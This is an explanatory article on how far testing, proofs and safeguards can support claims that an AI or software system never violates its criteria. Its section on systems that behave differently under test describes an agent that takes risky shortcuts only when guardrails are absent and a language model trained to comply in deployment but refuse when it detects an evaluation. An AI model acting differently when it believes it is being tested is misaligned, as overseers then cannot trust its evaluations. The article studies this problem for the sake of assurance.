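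Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, asked how far tests without a failure can raise the probability that software is perfect. In one example, the assessor assigns a probability of 50% to a failure rate of zero, 49% to rates above zero but below one in 1,000, and 1% to higher rates. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs places the 49% so close to zero that no test could detect the failures. With that prior, 100,000 failure-free tests raise the probability of perfection only from 50% to 50.5%, and no number of additional tests would raise it further.

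Zhao and colleagues consider this prior unreasonable, because people rarely have grounds to believe in one particular tiny rate. When they assumed that the non-zero rates followed a common type of smooth, single-peaked curve, 100,000 clean tests raised the probability of perfection to 96%. They offer these numbers as illustrations and do not claim that the priors are realistic.

Stronger assumptions make a claim of zero violations much easier to support. If the assessor could rule out every violation rate above zero but below one in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests would raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 99.995%. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, based acceptance rules on a similar quantity called *testability*, the probability that a program with a fault will fail a test. But Strigini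 and Povyakalo later objected that such a minimum failure rate is usually impossible to demonstrate. An AI evaluator would have to show that no system has violations rarer than one in 1,000, which the test was too small to determine.

It is easier to support the claim that a system will have no violations in its lifetime than the claim that it can never have one. Strigini and Povyakalo calculated the worst-case chance of future operation without failure when an assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults. If this probability is 50% and a fleet of cars has used the software for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80%. For longer periods, this worst-case chance falls towards 50%. If the prior probability is 10% and a system has had no violations in 3,000 test uses, the same formula gives a worst-case chance of 10.2% that it will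 have none in a lifetime of a million uses. That worst case is a violation rate of about one in 120,000 uses, which would usually produce no violations in the test but about eight in the lifetime.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended this to assessors who give probabilities for several ranges of rates. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the violation rate is at most one in a million, but assigns no separate probability to a rate of exactly zero. After 3,000 uses without a violation, their formula gives a worst-case probability of 33% that the next million uses will also have none.

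They warn that the most cautious prior for one claim may not be cautious for another. For example, under the seemingly pessimistic assumption that an imperfect system commits a violation on every use, a single clean use would "prove" that the system is perfect.

### Does an impossibility theorem rule out certification?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. The argument uses three properties of a verification procedure:

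- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system, so there are no false passes.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every aligned system, so there are no false fails.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

According to Agarwal, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. One theorem is that checking every input to a neural network is *NP-hard*, which means that, under a standard assumption, no fast method works for all networks. For systems that can run any computer program, no procedure can always give the right answer. Agarwal notes that this stronger result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have limited memory and precision.

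The other theorem concerns evidence, and its proof has four steps:

1. A tractable procedure can query only a finite number of inputs.
2. There are two systems that give the same outputs on all those inputs, although one is aligned and the other is not.
3. The procedure therefore gives both systems the same verdict.
4. If it certifies both, it makes a false pass. If it refuses both, it makes a false fail.

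Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the cutoff is at most 0.05. Systems with cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so queries anywhere else cannot distinguish them.

Random sampling still works in this example if the evaluator accepts a small chance of error. The share of inputs that produce a 0 equals θ, so θ can be treated as a violation rate with a threshold of 5%. With about 4,600 random inputs and an α of 5%, a system with a cutoff of 0.04 passes about 95% of the time. One with a cutoff of 0.06 passes less than once in 100,000 attempts. Agarwal accepts that statistical assurance is possible if the procedure is allowed a small probability of certifying a misaligned system. The theorem therefore rules out error-free verdicts,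 which statistical tests do not offer.

The example is also easier than it looks, because a single query at exactly 0.05 separates all systems with lower cutoffs from those with higher ones. Agarwal's general result for this example avoids the problem by setting the limit for alignment after the evaluator has chosen the queries. The proof also assumes that the procedure learns about a system only from its outputs. A procedure that could read θ in the code would have the answer immediately. Real AI systems have no single cutoff to query or read, but their developers can examine their internal workings.

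In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) similarly proves that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system will pass them all, and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. But the proof does not show how likely an evaluator is to encounter such a system, and it does not change the chance that a system over a threshold passes a test on randomly drawn uses.

### Systems that behave differently under test

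A system that can tell when it is being tested is a bigger problem, because its test results may not support even a threshold claim. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behaviour in tests cannot identify whether a system is aligned if three conditions hold:

- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of situations.
- The system can respond to cues that are more common in tests than in real use.
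- An aligned and a misaligned system could behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Under these conditions, both systems have the same probability of producing any given test result, so neither repeating the test nor using a better statistical method can tell the systems apart.

Santos-Grueiro simulated this with two software agents that had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always marked the safe route in the tests but were present only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when it detected few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in both settings.

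| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent's eight test failures give a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. Its actual rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times higher.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print a label for "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and a label for "comply" when they indicated deployment. The model printed the correct label every time on new prompts, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of switch, but not that models develop one without being trained to.

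The theorem follows almost immediately from its third condition, so its practical relevance depends on whether that condition holds for a particular system. Models often recognise tests, which makes the condition plausible but does not prove it.

Making tests harder to recognise limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on this difference that falls to zero when the system has no information about whether it is being tested. By a related calculation, the violation rates in testing and use are guaranteed to differ by at most 0.1 percentage points only if the system can tell the two apart with at most 50.05% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

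Tests may differ from real use, so evaluators can check a random sample of real uses after release. If the system cannot predict which uses they will check, it cannot behave well only for those. The sample can then support a claim that the violation rate in that period was below a threshold, but not that it was zero, because a rare trigger may not appear in the sample. Users may also encounter violations before the evaluators find them.

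### What could support a zero claim?

Testing every possible input can show that no criterion is violated, if the number of inputs is small enough. A component that receives one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and an evaluator who runs a million tests a second can check them all in 72 minutes. With two such numbers, the same test would take about 585,000 years. The output must also depend only on the input. If earlier messages or the time of day can affect the output, they count as part of the input. If the output is partly random, the evaluator has to check every output that each input could produce.

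A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody could test one by one. Agarwal lists solvers that can determine whether a network obeys certain simple mathematical rules over a limited range of inputs, though their running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Faster tools calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output, but these limits may be too loose to show whether the network obeys the rules.

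Agarwal tried one such tool on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The tool certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but gave no answer for regions covering 64% or more. Certifying those larger regions might have been a mistake, because the network was only 95% accurate and may have output less than 0.5 somewhere in them.

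A proof also needs an exact specification. "The output is at least 0.5" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of weapon instructions that covers every language, code and indirect hint. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two further problems. The proof may contain an error, and then the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. The proof also applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real product and environment. They expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs but not to remove this possible mismatch. In 2011, they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

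Developers can also make a violation impossible by restricting what the system can output. A customer-service bot that can only choose from 50 approved replies cannot write weapon instructions, however its model behaves. This assumes that users cannot bypass the restriction and that every approved reply is harmless in every context. Even "yes" could be dangerous if a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Tight restrictions also make a general-purpose AI system much less useful.

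A simple safeguard can help even if it might be imperfect. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for systems with two protective parts, which fail only if both parts fail. If one part's failure rate and the other's probability of being imperfect are known, the probability that the system fails in one use is at most their product. Suppose an AI agent attempts an unauthorised payment once in 1,000 uses, and a short program is meant to block such payments. If the program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the probability of an unauthorised payment in a given use is at most one in 100,000.

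This bound averages over a 99% chance that the program blocks every unauthorised payment and a 1% chance that it lets some or all through. The calculation assumes that, given these two probabilities, the agent's attempts are independent of whether the program has a fault. A second AI model would be a poor choice for the blocking program because it would be too complex for anyone to give it a high probability of being perfect.

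Doubts about separate proofs add up just as test errors do. If we are 99% sure that each of 20 proofs is correct, we are guaranteed only to be at least 80% sure that all of them are.

### Violations that no criterion describes

None of these methods covers a harm that is missing from the list of criteria. An exhaustive test checks every input only for the violations that the grader looks for, and a proof covers only its specification. A restriction on outputs blocks what its designers thought to exclude, and blocks other harms only by chance. For example, if nobody has listed a criterion on false medical advice, a proof that an AI system never reveals a patient's medical records would still be correct even if the system told a patient to take a fatal dose.

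If someone later adds the missing criterion, the evaluator can grade stored outputs from earlier tests against it, provided that those tests included relevant requests. If the earlier test was exhaustive, its stored outputs can show whether the system violates the new criterion without running the system again. If the evaluator instead has a proof that covers only the old criteria, the new one requires a new specification and another proof.
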